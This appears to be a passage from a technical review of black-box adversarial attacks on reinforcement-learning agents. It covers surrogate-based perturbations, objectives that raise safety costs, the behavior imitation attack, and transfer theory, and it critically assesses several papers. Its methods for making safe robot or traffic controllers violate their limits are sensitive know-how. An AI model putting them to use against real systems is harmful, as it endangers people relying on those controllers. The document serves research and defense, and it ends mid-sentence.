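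As a rough calculation, suppose an agent chooses one of its six actions half the time and each of the other five 10% of the time. If a disturbance changes the game so much that the new action at a given step is unrelated to the original one, the two will match with a probability of $0.5^2 + 5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.30$. The action will therefore change 70% of the time, even if the attack isn't aimed at changing it. With six equally common actions, the figure is 83%. A success rate above 70% at a very large perturbation budget may show only that the perturbation disrupted the game.

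The attacker in this test had also never recorded the A2C or Rainbow victim. Zhao and colleagues take the results as evidence that the perturbations transfer between training algorithms, but a general disruption would produce the same results. If the A2C agent still sampled its actions, some would have changed without any perturbation, which might also explain why it seemed easier to attack. If the victims stacked their own screens, the perturbed screen stayed in their input for the next few decisions, so the shortest delays don't test a delayed effect.

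In the truck example, the truck has to drive normally for five seconds and then make one particular mistake, but the success rate counts any changed action at the chosen step and doesn't measure what the victim does before it. A stronger test would compare the perturbation with noise of the same size and measure changes in the victim's actions at every step. If the attack controls the timing, changes should be rare before the chosen step and common at that step.

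Zhao and colleagues call their attack a generalization of one by Lin and colleagues that steers an agent toward a chosen game state. Lin and colleagues' attack uses a network trained on video to predict future screens for many possible action sequences. The attacker picks the sequence that ends closest to the target state and perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the first action in that sequence. This is closer to what the truck attacker needs because it specifies an outcome, but steering the victim takes more than one perturbation, and computing the perturbations requires the victim's weights.

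### Later sequence models

Few later attacks predict the victim's actions with a sequence model. The clearest evidence on how well such predictions can work comes from research on how to monitor agents. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) predicted the next five actions of agents playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their predictor included a transformer and was trained on up to 50,000 recorded steps.

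Given only the current state and action, the predictor got all five actions right 40% of the time for MuZero, an agent that plans by simulating possible futures. With access to MuZero's plans, this rose to 87%. An attacker with only recordings would not have those plans. If errors were independent, 40% for all five actions would mean about 83% for each, close to Zhao and colleagues' ten-action figures for CartPole and Space Invaders. Sokoban has many different levels, so the predictor had less opportunity to memorize games.

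For two agents that don't plan explicitly, Chung and colleagues also trained a world model, a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions. They ran each agent inside it for five steps and gave the predictor the result. This worked better than using MuZero's plans, as long as the world model was accurate. When they made the world model smaller or the environment partly random, the predictor's accuracy generally dropped more than it did for the planning agents. A black-box attacker would have to run a surrogate in place of the victim, which would add the surrogate's errors to the world model's.

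Transformers could also replace the LSTMs in Zhao and colleagues' design. The survey *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two candidates that learn from fixed recordings. The Decision Transformer predicts actions from past states, past actions and the reward still to come, so the attacker would need recorded rewards. The Trajectory Transformer also predicts future states and rewards, which would let the attacker forecast the game and the victim's actions together. Their designers wanted good policies, but an attacker would have to train them to reproduce the victim's mistakes too.

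Attacks from 2025 and 2026 mostly use these tools for other purposes. He et al. use a sequence model to generate perturbations that work together over several steps. In SEBA, Huang et al. use a world model to reduce the attacker's interactions with the real environment. *WMAttack* (2026) attacks agents that contain a world model of their own. These agents keep an internal state from step to step, so a false observation can affect later decisions even after the attacker has stopped. This would make them more suitable targets for a delayed attack than a DQN, which retains no information about a screen once it leaves the frame stack.

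*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* comes closest to forecasting the victim's behavior. Its attack uses a dynamics model to compare possible actions one step ahead. Alternating between this model and the surrogate policy would instead forecast the victim's behavior several steps ahead.

Data from earlier steps might help most when the attacker sees less than the victim does. Saleh and colleagues trained a traffic-light clone on data from one of four roads, using a feedforward network with no access to earlier steps. The recent light settings would have shown which of the other roads had just had a green light, and so where queues were probably short. A sequence model could use this to infer some of what the attacker can't see, and perhaps come closer to the accuracy of a clone with data from all four roads.

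## Turning the surrogate into a perturbation: what the attacker optimizes

Zhao and colleagues' perturbations changed more actions than random noise did but lowered the return about as much. This may be because the attacker could not control which wrong action the victim took. The attacker has to choose a function, called the objective, and use the surrogate's gradients to increase or decrease it. The choice of objective determines what kind of mistake the perturbation causes.

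### From any wrong action to the worst one

Let $\hat\pi$ be the surrogate, s the true observation, δ a perturbation within the budget, and $a_0$ the action that the surrogate prefers at s. The simplest objective makes that action unlikely:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \hat\pi(a_0 \mid s+\delta).$$

Huang and colleagues' FGSM attack perturbs the observation to make the agent's original action less likely. This doesn't suit a robot with continuous actions, such as the force on each joint, because a slightly different force has almost the same effect. For such victims, the attacker can choose the perturbation $\delta$ to maximize the divergence $D_{KL}(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s))$, which pushes the surrogate's whole action distribution away from the original one.

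A second objective makes a chosen action $a^\dagger$ likely. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) gives a version for victims that always take their top action:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \Big[\hat\pi(a^\dagger\mid s+\delta)-\max_{a\neq a^\dagger}\hat\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\Big].$$

Once the difference is positive, the surrogate prefers the chosen action to every other.

The attacker still has to decide which action to choose. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, pick the one with the lowest action value and minimize the cross-entropy loss for it:

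$$a_w=\arg\min_a \hat Q(s,a),\qquad \min_{\delta}\ -\log\hat\pi(a_w\mid s+\delta).$$

They point out that making the best action less likely, as Huang and colleagues do, won't necessarily make the worst one more likely. In their own experiments, they took Q from the victim, but a black-box attacker has to use an estimate, $\hat Q$.

This objective may achieve nothing against a greedy victim if the budget is too small to make the worst action its top choice, even when the budget is large enough to induce another fairly bad action. An alternative is to minimize the expected value, $\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,\hat Q(s,a)$, which weights each action's value by its probability. The policy receives the false observation, but the values are for the true one because the environment transitions from its true state.

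The fourth objective replaces value with harm. If $\hat C(s,a)$ estimates the cost of an action, such as the number of safety violations that will follow, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,\hat C(s,a).$$

### What a changed action costs

Suppose the surrogate gives three actions the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their true values are 10, 9.8 and 2. If the attacker only makes the first action unlikely, the victim will probably switch to the second and lose 0.2. Forcing the third action costs 8, or 40 times as much. (These values assume that the victim plays normally afterward.)

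The gradients show why the first objective favors the second action. A policy network computes a score, called a logit, for each action, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The table shows how strongly two of the objectives push each logit up (+) or down (−) in this example.

| Objective | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the first action unlikely | −0.090 | +0.081 | +0.009 |
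| Lower the expected value | −0.088 | +0.009 | +0.079 |

The plain flip pushes the second logit nine times as hard as the third, whereas including the values pushes the third almost nine times as hard as the second. The attacker can't change the logits directly, so their actual movement depends on how they respond to changes in the observation.

Forcing the worst action is also harder. To make the third action the top choice, the attacker has to raise its probability relative to the first by a factor of 90, compared with 10 for the second. With a small perturbation budget, the attacker may only be able to force the second action. A victim that samples its actions is easier to harm, because the third action doesn't have to become the most likely one. If the attacker raises its probability from 1% to 11% and lowers the first action's by the same amount, the victim loses 0.8 on average, four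 times as much as it loses from a certain switch to the second.

A cloned policy alone doesn't contain these values. The attacker could guess that the victim's rarest action is its worst. That guess would be right in this example, but wrong if the second action were worth 2 and the third 9.8.

### Where the attacker gets the values

To estimate values, the attacker needs recorded rewards, a copy of the environment or contact with the victim. Behzadan and Hsu took their values from a DQfD surrogate, mainly to learn when to perturb. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) also describes the Robust Sarsa attack, for attackers without access to the victim's critic (the network that estimates values while the agent trains). The attacker trains its own critic for the victim's policy, then looks for actions to which this critic assigns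 low values. Adding a training term that makes the critic's estimates more robust lowered the victims' rewards further in most settings.

An attacker with a policy and a critic may not need gradients. Pattanaik and colleagues' simplest attack draws several random perturbations, checks which action each would cause, and keeps the perturbation whose action has the lowest value in the true state. They ran it on the victim's own networks, but an attacker could use a surrogate policy and critic instead. In the example, the attack would keep a perturbation that causes the third action if it drew one.

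The attack in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* learns the values indirectly. At each step, a director proposes an action for the victim, and an actor computes a perturbation to induce it. The director's reward is the negative of the victim's, so it learns which actions most reduce the victim's total reward over an episode. A surrogate could provide the victim's gradients, which the actor uses, but the director would still need the victim or a good simulation of it, because it learns while the victim acts on perturbed observations.

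### Raising cost instead of lowering reward

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent receives a cost signal as well as a reward. It tries to maximize its return while keeping the expected total cost of an episode below a limit. A robot might earn reward for speed and incur a cost of one for every step in which it exceeds a speed limit.

Lowering the reward of an agent trained under safety constraints can make it safer. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots, using the victims' own policies and critics. One attack, which pushes the agent's action distribution away from the original, lowered reward well but failed to raise cost, the measure of safety violations. On a task in which a car drives in circles, it did worse than random noise. Liu and colleagues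 suggest that an agent doing its task badly may stay away from the dangerous regions.

They then maximized the victim's estimated cost instead, as in the fourth objective above. In the Car-Run task, with a budget of 0.05, the average cost per episode rose from 0.16 to 184. Perturbations that maximized the victim's estimated *reward* also raised the cost to 184, while the reward itself rose from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have noticed nothing wrong. The cost rose in this case because the safety limit had kept the car from earning more reward, and behavior that earned more also broke the limit.

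This could help a black-box attacker whose recordings include rewards but not costs, but the attacker would need good value estimates for the unsafe states that a safe victim avoids. Even with the victims' own critics, the method didn't always work as intended. In Drone-Circle, the reward-maximizing attack reduced reward from 707 to 122 and raised cost only from 4.6 to 20.

### Fan and colleagues' attack: three models in a chain

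*Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026, revised October 2026) describes an attack on safe agents that doesn't require the victim's weights, its critics or the true safety rules. In the revised version, the attacker starts with 20 recorded safe episodes (6,000 transitions) and can also act in the environment. The attacker learns the same three kinds of model as in the attack on robot controllers described earlier: a surrogate policy $\hat\pi$, a dynamics model $\hat f$ and a constraint score ψ, which rates how unsafe a state is.

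Recordings of safe behavior contain few violations, so the attacker has to infer the safety rules from what the victim avoids. The February version uses inverse constrained reinforcement learning for this. The attacker trains agents to earn the task's reward, compares them with the recorded victim and fits a score that penalizes what these agents do and the victim doesn't:

$$\max_{\psi}\ \sum_j\left[V_\psi(\pi_j)-V_\psi(\pi^*)\right]-R(\psi).$$

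Here $V_\psi(\pi)$ is a policy's expected total score, $\pi_j$ are the attacker's agents so far, $\pi^*$ is the victim, and $R$ keeps the network's weights small. The attacker then trains the next agent to earn reward without exceeding the victim's total score, and repeats the process. If a fast agent keeps running past a boundary where the victim always turns back, the states beyond the boundary get a high score.

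The score can't distinguish what the victim does for safety from what it does out of habit. If the victim always passes an obstacle on the left for no particular reason, passing on the right may be scored as a violation. The method also needs task rewards during training, so the attacker's copy of the environment has to supply them.

To compute a perturbation, the attacker connects the three models:

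$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \psi\big(\hat f(s,\hat\pi(s+\delta))\big).$$

The surrogate turns the false observation into an action, the dynamics model turns the action and the true state into a next state, and the constraint score rates that state. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of three factors:

$$\nabla_\delta\psi=\left(\frac{\partial\hat\pi}{\partial\delta}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial\hat f}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{s'}\psi.$$

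The first factor gives the effect of the observation on the action, the second gives the effect of the action on the next state, and the third is the direction in which the next state becomes less safe. Suppose a vehicle has one sensor reading and one steering command. Raising the reading by 1 increases the steering command by 2, each unit of steering moves the vehicle 0.1 meters toward a wall within one step, and the score rises by 3 per meter. The gradient is 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so a perturbation of 0.05 to the reading should raise the score by 0.03.

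The gradient is zero if any factor is zero, and if one factor has the wrong sign, the perturbation steers the vehicle away from the wall. The surrogate is needed only for the first factor, and it doesn't have to predict the size of the victim's response accurately, because each step uses only the gradient's sign. The dynamics model may be the weakest part in the February version, where it learns only from recordings of the victim but must predict the results of actions the victim rarely takes.

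The objective also covers only one step ahead, which may be enough for a speed limit. If a collision takes 20 steps to develop, the score has to rise gradually as the danger approaches, or the attacker gets no useful direction. The cost critics that Liu and colleagues used also estimate later costs.

### Problems in the algorithm and the theory

The algorithm in the February version differs from the objective because it gives the dynamics model the perturbed state instead of the true one, computing $\psi(\hat f(s+\delta,\hat\pi(s+\delta)))$. The attacker can then raise the predicted score by making the vehicle appear closer to the wall, even though this doesn't move the real vehicle. This may be a mistake only in the pseudocode, but if the code does the same, the attack wastes part of its perturbation budget.

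The theorem offered in support of the attack has a similar problem. It assumes that the learned score is always within ξ of the true score, and concludes that a perturbed state with a learned score above η has a true score above η − ξ. But the environment never enters the perturbed state. It is in $s$ when the victim acts on $s+\delta$, so the theorem doesn't show that a real violation follows.

Fan and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the total cost that an attack with a given budget can cause, and suggest using it to choose the budget. Their proof assumes that the perturbation leaves the victim's action unchanged, although the attack is meant to change it. In four tests on one task, the calculated limits ranged from 179 to 238 and the observed costs from 42 to 141. Even with a valid limit, an attacker could only rule out budgets too small to cause a desired cost, and could not confirm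 that a given budget is large enough.

### How well the attack worked

The October revision tests the attack on four tasks in the Bullet physics simulator and on one map in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with three budgets for each. In 12 of the 15 conditions, the attack did better than every baseline with the same access. In 7 of those 12, it also did better than the attacks with privileged access, which can use information such as the victim's gradients. The three budgets on a task aren't fully independent tests, so the 15 conditions are weaker evidence about other tasks than 15 separate tasks would be.

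The seven wins by the attacker who knows less must come from a better objective or better optimization, not from the lack of access, because an attacker with the victim's weights could run the same attack with the victim in place of the surrogate. Running the attack both ways would show how much less effective it is with the surrogate, but the February version doesn't include that comparison among its baselines.

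The February version gives costs for its own four tasks, with 100 recorded episodes for each. Two use a four-legged "ant" robot, and two use a rolling ball. The table shows the average return and cost of the undisturbed victim and the surrogate, then the victim's cost under attack at the largest budget (0.1 for the ant and 0.2 for the ball).

| Task | Victim: return / cost | Surrogate: return / cost | Victim's cost under attack |
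|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,398 / 23.6 | 1,342 / 22.7 | over 65 |
| Ant, position limit | 2,066 / 77.9 | 2,068 / 61.4 | about 500 |
| Ball, running | 1,369 / 146.0 | 5,019 / 240.5 | about 180 |
| Ball, circling | 92 / 0.0 | 534 / 118.0 | about 70 |

On the ant tasks, the privileged attacks stayed below 40 and 150. On the running-ball task, the attack that maximizes the cost estimated by the victim's own critic did about as well as Fan and colleagues' attack.

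Two of the victims weren't very safe even before the attack. The ant with the speed limit had an average cost of 23.6, above the permitted 20, although Fan and colleagues describe all four victims as within their limits. The running ball already had a cost of 146, and the attack raised it by less than a quarter. The circling ball and the ant with the position limit are better evidence of the attack's effect, although that ant's cost varied a lot even without an attack, with a standard deviation of 153.

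The privileged attacks may also have been weak. Liu and colleagues raised a running ant's cost from 1.3 to 66 by maximizing the cost critic, with a perturbation budget of only 0.025. Comparable attacks had surprisingly little effect on Fan and colleagues' ants, though the tasks and victims differ.

Another experiment in the February version raises the same doubt. Fan and colleagues ran the cost-maximizing attack with the true safety constraint and again with the learned one. On the ant with the speed limit, the cost stayed between 23 and 25 in both cases, about where it was without an attack. At the largest budget, the running ball's cost rose to 171 with the true constraint and 156 with the learned one, but at the three smaller budgets the learned constraint left it below 146, its cost without an attack. Fan and colleagues conclude that their framework generalizes to other attacks, but on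 the ant tasks the two versions gave similar results mainly because neither worked.

### Is the surrogate still a copy?

Fan and colleagues write that the surrogates earn rewards comparable to the victims'. This is true of the two ants, but the surrogate for the running ball earned almost four times its victim's return. The surrogate for the circling ball earned almost six times its victim's return, with an average cost of 118 compared with zero for the victim. Both ball surrogates had learned to do the task faster and less safely than their victims.

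The training objective doesn't rule this out, because it trains the surrogate to earn as much reward as the victim and collect no more of the learned cost, but doesn't compare their actions in individual states. Fan and colleagues don't report how closely the surrogates' actions match the victims'. In model-extraction terms, the method is designed for something like accuracy rather than fidelity.

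Yet the attack raised the circling ball's cost from 0 to about 70. A surrogate can behave quite differently from the victim and still react in the same direction to small changes in the observation. A cautious driver and a reckless one both steer left when an obstacle appears on the right, so a false obstacle would push both the same way. This may explain the result, but Fan and colleagues don't compare the two policies' responses.

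The recordings don't have to come from the victim, and in one case in the October revision they come from elsewhere. The surrogate then learns how an agent can do the task within the same limits, but nothing about this victim's habits. This attack is closer to Huang and colleagues' use of a separately trained agent than to cloning. Keeping the attacker from recording the victim would not stop it if the attacker could record another safe agent on the same task.

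### Training the perturbations on the victim itself

The behavior imitation attack (BIA) does without a surrogate. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, train a second policy, ν, that receives the true state and outputs the false state $\hat s$ that the victim will see. Together, the two policies behave like a single one:

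$$(\pi\circ\nu)(a\mid s)=\sum_{\hat s}\nu(\hat s\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid\hat s).$$

The attacker wants this combined policy to match a target behavior. It can't compute gradients through the victim, so Yamabe and colleagues treat the victim as part of the environment. From the point of view of ν, choosing a false state is an action, and whatever the victim and the environment do next is the result:

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

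An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train ν. The reward comes from a GAIL discriminator, which compares the disturbed victim's behavior with demonstrations of the target behavior. These demonstrations show what the attacker wants the victim to do, whereas Fan and colleagues' recordings show what it normally does.

Yamabe and colleagues tested BIA on ten simulated robot-arm tasks in five opposite pairs, such as opening and closing a window. The victim had learned one task of a pair, and the attacker used 20 demonstrations to try to make it do the other. Using only four demonstrations changed the results little. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on standardized observations. The table gives the victim's average reward on the attacker's task in four of the ten cases. "Targeted PGD" uses the victim's weights to push each action toward that of a policy trained for the attacker's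 task. The last column gives that policy's own reward.

| Attacker's task | Random noise | Targeted PGD | BIA | Target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 947 | 1,666 | 3,962 | 4,543 |
| Open window | 322 | 515 | 566 | 4,508 |
| Close drawer | 1,069 | 2,891 | 4,760 | 4,868 |
| Lock door | 589 | 640 | 2,043 | 3,845 |

BIA had a higher average than targeted PGD on all ten tasks, although the difference on the window-opening task is small compared with the variation between episodes. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to planning. Targeted PGD computes each perturbation separately, and at many states it couldn't get the victim close to the desired action within the budget. BIA can induce an imperfect action now if that makes a later action easier to induce. A surrogate attack that copied the targeted PGD objective would have the same limit even with a perfect surrogate.

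The method requires long contact with the victim, which has to act on false observations throughout the training of ν. Yamabe and colleagues also describe a "no-box" version, in which the attacker sees only the states and not the victim's actions, and it performed almost as well. "No-box" refers only to what the attacker observes, however, and the attacker still has to feed the victim chosen inputs. To make a robot arm close a window it was trained to open, an attacker using this method would first have to make it fail at opening the window many times, unless they had a copy of the arm and its controller to practice on. The method is also less effective when the observations are images, because ν then has to choose a value for every pixel.

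## Why perturbations transfer, and whether the surrogate beats noise or a fixed rule

An attacker who can't test perturbations on the victim computes them on a surrogate and relies on the victim to react the same way. Whether the victim does depends less on how often the two policies choose the same action than on how similarly they respond to small changes in their input. A surrogate is therefore sometimes unnecessary, because the attacker can guess the victim's response without one.

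### A linear example

Suppose a victim has four inputs and two actions, pushing left and pushing right. Its action margin is the value of pushing right minus the value of pushing left, and it pushes right when the margin is positive. The margin is a weighted sum of the inputs. The surrogate has the same form but different weights, and the attacker uses FGSM on it with a budget of 0.1.

| Input | Observation | Victim's weight | Surrogate's weight | Perturbation | Effect on victim's margin |
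|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.05 |

Before the attack, the victim's margin is 0.3 and the surrogate's is 0.15, so both push right. The perturbation lowers the victim's margin by 0.35, to −0.05, and the victim pushes left. With the victim's own weights, the attacker could have lowered the margin by 0.45. Randomly moving each input up or down by 0.1 changes the victim's action in only 2 of the 16 possible combinations.

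For a victim with weights v and a surrogate with weights w, the change in the victim's margin is

$$\Delta = -\varepsilon\sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i).$$

The sizes of the surrogate's weights don't affect the attack. This surrogate gives input 1 half the victim's weight and input 2 twice the victim's, and neither error weakens the attack. The wrong sign on input 4 reduces the attack's effect on the margin by only 0.10, because the victim hardly uses that input. If the surrogate had the wrong sign on input 1 instead, the margin would fall by only 0.05 and the victim would still push right.

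A surrogate with weights (−1, 1, 1, 1) has the same margin as the victim at this observation, 0.3, but its perturbation *raises* the victim's margin by 0.15. If every recorded observation were a multiple of this one, the surrogate would agree with the victim on all of them, and the attacker could not tell from the recordings that the perturbation would fail. Real recordings vary more, but a victim that balances a pole well still encounters a narrow range of observations in which the inputs tend to move together, so many sets of weights can fit its actions.

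A surrogate doesn't need to output actions. Inkawhich and colleagues trained a next-screen predictor on Atari recordings, and its perturbations lowered the victims' scores even though it had no actions to compare with theirs. They argue that a surrogate only has to use the input in a similar way to the victim, so that their gradients have a similar shape. Action agreement still matters in one respect, because the attacker has to know which action to steer the victim away from. If the surrogate predicts a push to the left when the victim would push right, FGSM makes the left push less attractive, and the victim becomes more certain of pushing right.

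### Gradient size and gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a similar formula for any model whose loss is roughly linear over the range of the perturbation. If the budget limits the total (L2) size of the change, the victim's loss rises by

$$\Delta\ell=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat\ell^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|_2}=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2\cos\varphi,$$

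where $\hat\ell$ is the surrogate's loss, $\ell$ the victim's, and φ the angle between their gradients. A white-box attack has a cosine of 1. In the example above, the cosine is 0.72, so an attacker with this kind of budget would get 72% of the white-box effect.

Transfer also depends on the size of the victim's gradient, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. This helps explain why attacks can transfer well in one direction but not the other, which the cosine between the two gradients can't explain because it is the same both ways. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compares policies trained separately for the same simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, 98% of the adversarial states for a PPO policy also worked against an A2C policy, but only 13% of those for the A2C policy worked against the PPO policy. The A2C policy may react more strongly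 to any disturbance.

Demontis and colleagues note that if a surrogate's loss changes a lot when the attacker trains it on a different sample of the same data, a perturbation may exploit a quirk of that one surrogate. Simpler or more strongly regularized models vary less and typically make better surrogates. An attacker who trains a large network until it fits every recorded action might therefore improve the surrogate's action agreement but make the perturbations worse.

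The best evidence that gradient alignment causes transfer comes from an experiment that changed the alignment deliberately. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of small digit classifiers, half trained to have parallel gradients and half to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on reinforcement learning agents.

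### Where deep networks depart from the example

Unlike a linear model's gradient, a deep network's gradient changes with the input, so two networks can have similar gradients at the original observation and different ones a short distance away. According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), the gradients of the surrogate and victim may differ more with each step of an iterative attack. If they do, the later steps adapt the perturbation to the surrogate alone.

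*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) lists several remedies for this overfitting in attacks on image classifiers, including momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. Inkawhich and colleagues tried momentum on Atari agents and found it no better than a single step of FGSM. They suspect that agents differ from each other more than classifiers do, because each agent gathers its own training data. If they are right, a more precise attack on the surrogate would help little against the target.

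Perturbations also transfer between large networks whose gradients seem to have nothing in common. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied five classifiers of photographs and found their gradients to be orthogonal (at right angles), a case in which the linear formula predicts no transfer. Yet perturbations computed on one network, averaging about 23 of 255 brightness levels, made each of the others misclassify between 75% and 93% of the images. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the similar locations of the networks' decision boundaries, where a network switches from one answer to another.

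The number of inputs may also be part of the explanation. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size for n inputs, which is 0.5 for CartPole's four inputs but 0.006 for the 28,224 inputs of an Atari observation. If the surrogate's and victim's gradients had a cosine of 0.1 on Atari, they would be nearly perpendicular, but a perturbation along the surrogate's gradient would still be about 17 times as effective as a random one.

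Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how close the decision boundaries of different digit classifiers are. Perturbations reached the surrogate's boundary at an average L2 size of 1.64, and the other network's boundary was on average 0.32 away from that point. A perturbation about 20% larger than the surrogate requires is therefore often enough to fool the other network. This favors FGSM, which always uses the whole perturbation budget, over methods that stop as soon as the surrogate's answer changes. The boundaries were furthest away in random directions, which is why noise seldom fools such classifiers.

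Even when the surrogate and the victim have similar decision boundaries, a perturbation may not cause the mistake the attacker wants. In Liu and colleagues' tests, perturbations designed to produce a particular wrong label almost never produced that label on another network, unless the attacker computed them on several networks at once. When the victim has many possible actions, a count of changed actions doesn't show how often the attack forced the one the attacker wanted.

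Transfer can also fail altogether, even when both models are vulnerable to direct attacks. Tramèr and colleagues built a set of digit images on which perturbations didn't transfer between two such models, a linear and a quadratic classifier. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) suggests that transfer is more likely when the victim's boundary is the simpler one. Transfer also depends on the type of network. In a benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), perturbations computed jointly on four convolutional networks fooled one of those four 99.4% of the time, but an unseen vision transformer only 32.2%. Most published attacks on game-playing agents pair a convolutional surrogate with a convolutional victim, so their results may overstate how well perturbations transfer to other designs.

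### A traffic controller that a fixed rule disrupts just as well

In the linear example, the surrogate supplies only the sign for each input, so it adds nothing if the attacker already knows the signs. Saleh and colleagues found a case close to this in their simulated traffic-light controller.

The controller bases its decisions on 16 numbers, the reported queue and waiting time in each of eight lanes. The attacker may only add nonexistent vehicles to the two queues on one road, up to 10 per lane at the lower budget and 20 at the higher. The table shows the average waiting time of all vehicles, in seconds, over eight simulations.

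| Attack | Lower budget | Higher budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Surrogate that sees one road | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Surrogate that sees all four roads | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always report the longest permitted queue | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Inflate the queues at random | 9.8 | 16.2 |

The surrogate that sees all four roads copies the controller much better, with 99% action agreement compared with 79%, but it did only slightly more damage at the lower budget and slightly less at the higher. Saleh and colleagues tested whether the two attacks were equivalent to within two seconds and could not confirm that they were, so they call the results comparable. In a separate comparison under the same restrictions, an attacker who used the controller's own gradients caused an average wait of 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the surrogate.

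Always reporting the longest permitted queue requires no surrogate, no recordings and no knowledge of the controller, yet it did at least as much harm as the surrogate attack. This is because the attacker can only lengthen the two reported queues, and a longer queue generally leads the controller to give that road more green time while the other roads wait. The road's share of green time rose from 46% without an attack to 66% at the lower budget and 72% at the higher, which fits this explanation. A surrogate in this setting is useful for little more than choosing at each step whether to inflate a queue to the limit or leave it alone.

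The restriction on the attacker limited the damage far more than the lack of access did. When Saleh and colleagues let the white-box attacker change any reported number in either direction, the average wait rose to 56.4 seconds. The right sign for each change is no longer obvious in that setting, so a good surrogate might matter a great deal, but they didn't test one.

The gap between the surrogate and random inflation may show only that larger false reports do more harm. Like the fixed rule, the random attack only adds vehicles, so its changes already go in the right direction and differ from the rule's mainly in size. If it draws each number evenly between zero and the limit, it adds half as many vehicles as the rule on average. At the higher budget, it would then add about 10 per lane, as the fixed rule does at the lower budget, and the delays in these two cases are close (16.2 and 17.5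 seconds).

Saleh and colleagues still see uses for the surrogate. It altered the report at 77% of decisions instead of all of them, which could make the attack harder to notice. They didn't compare this with reporting the longest queue at a random 77% of decisions. That comparison would show whether the surrogate's timing is better than random timing.

The other use is to choose a goal, either to disrupt traffic in general or to shorten the wait on the attacker's own road. The tables don't compare the two goals, and every method that caused substantial delay shifted it onto the other roads anyway. At the lower budget, random inflation gave the shortest wait on the attacker's road, at 1.1 seconds, compared with 1.7 for the surrogate and 2.1 for the fixed rule.

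The preprint is inconsistent about how many controllers the attack was tested on. Its results section reports five independently trained victims, whose average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds at the lower budget, but its limitations section says all the results come from a single trained controller and leaves other victims to future work. If the results section is correct, the main victim was unusually easy to disrupt, since its average wait under attack was 15.4 seconds, compared with 10.0 to 13.3 for the others. The comparison with the fixed rule covers only the main victim.

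### Which other victims have an obvious direction?

CartPole probably has a fixed rule that works. Anyone who understands the task knows that a controller pushes the cart toward the side the pole leans to, so an attacker can make it push left by reporting a pole that leans further left. It is less obvious which way to shift the cart's reported position and velocity, but the pole's angle and angular velocity usually matter most.

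Tramèr and colleagues describe a rule that needs data but no surrogate, in which the attacker averages the inputs in each of two classes and moves an input along the difference between the averages. They prove that this works against simple classifiers under certain conditions on the data, and find that it can work against more complex ones. An attacker with CartPole recordings could average the observations that preceded left pushes, subtract the average of those that preceded right pushes, and use the signs of the result as a fixed perturbation. This perturbation can serve as a baseline for a cloned network, which adds little to the attack if it can't do better.

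In an Atari game, nobody can guess the signs of the changes to thousands of pixels, so a surrogate should have a larger advantage. But an attacker allowed to make a few large changes may not need the signs. When Huang and colleagues let FGSM change a few pixels of a Pong screen by a lot, the resulting perturbation was effectively a fake second ball below the real one, which a person could have drawn by hand. Perturbations of this type computed on agents trained with other algorithms were nearly as effective as white-box ones in most of the games, presumably because any competent Pong agent reacts to a ball.

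### Imitated and independently trained surrogates

When a surrogate does help, the attacker can build it by copying the victim or by training an agent on the same task without observing the victim. Two studies from 2019 compare these options directly, and their results conflict.

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained surrogates to imitate a DQN in TORCS, a driving simulator. Their attacker sees more than the victim's actions. For each recorded observation i, it also receives the victim's vector of action values, $q_i$, and trains the surrogate's values, $\hat q_i$, to minimize

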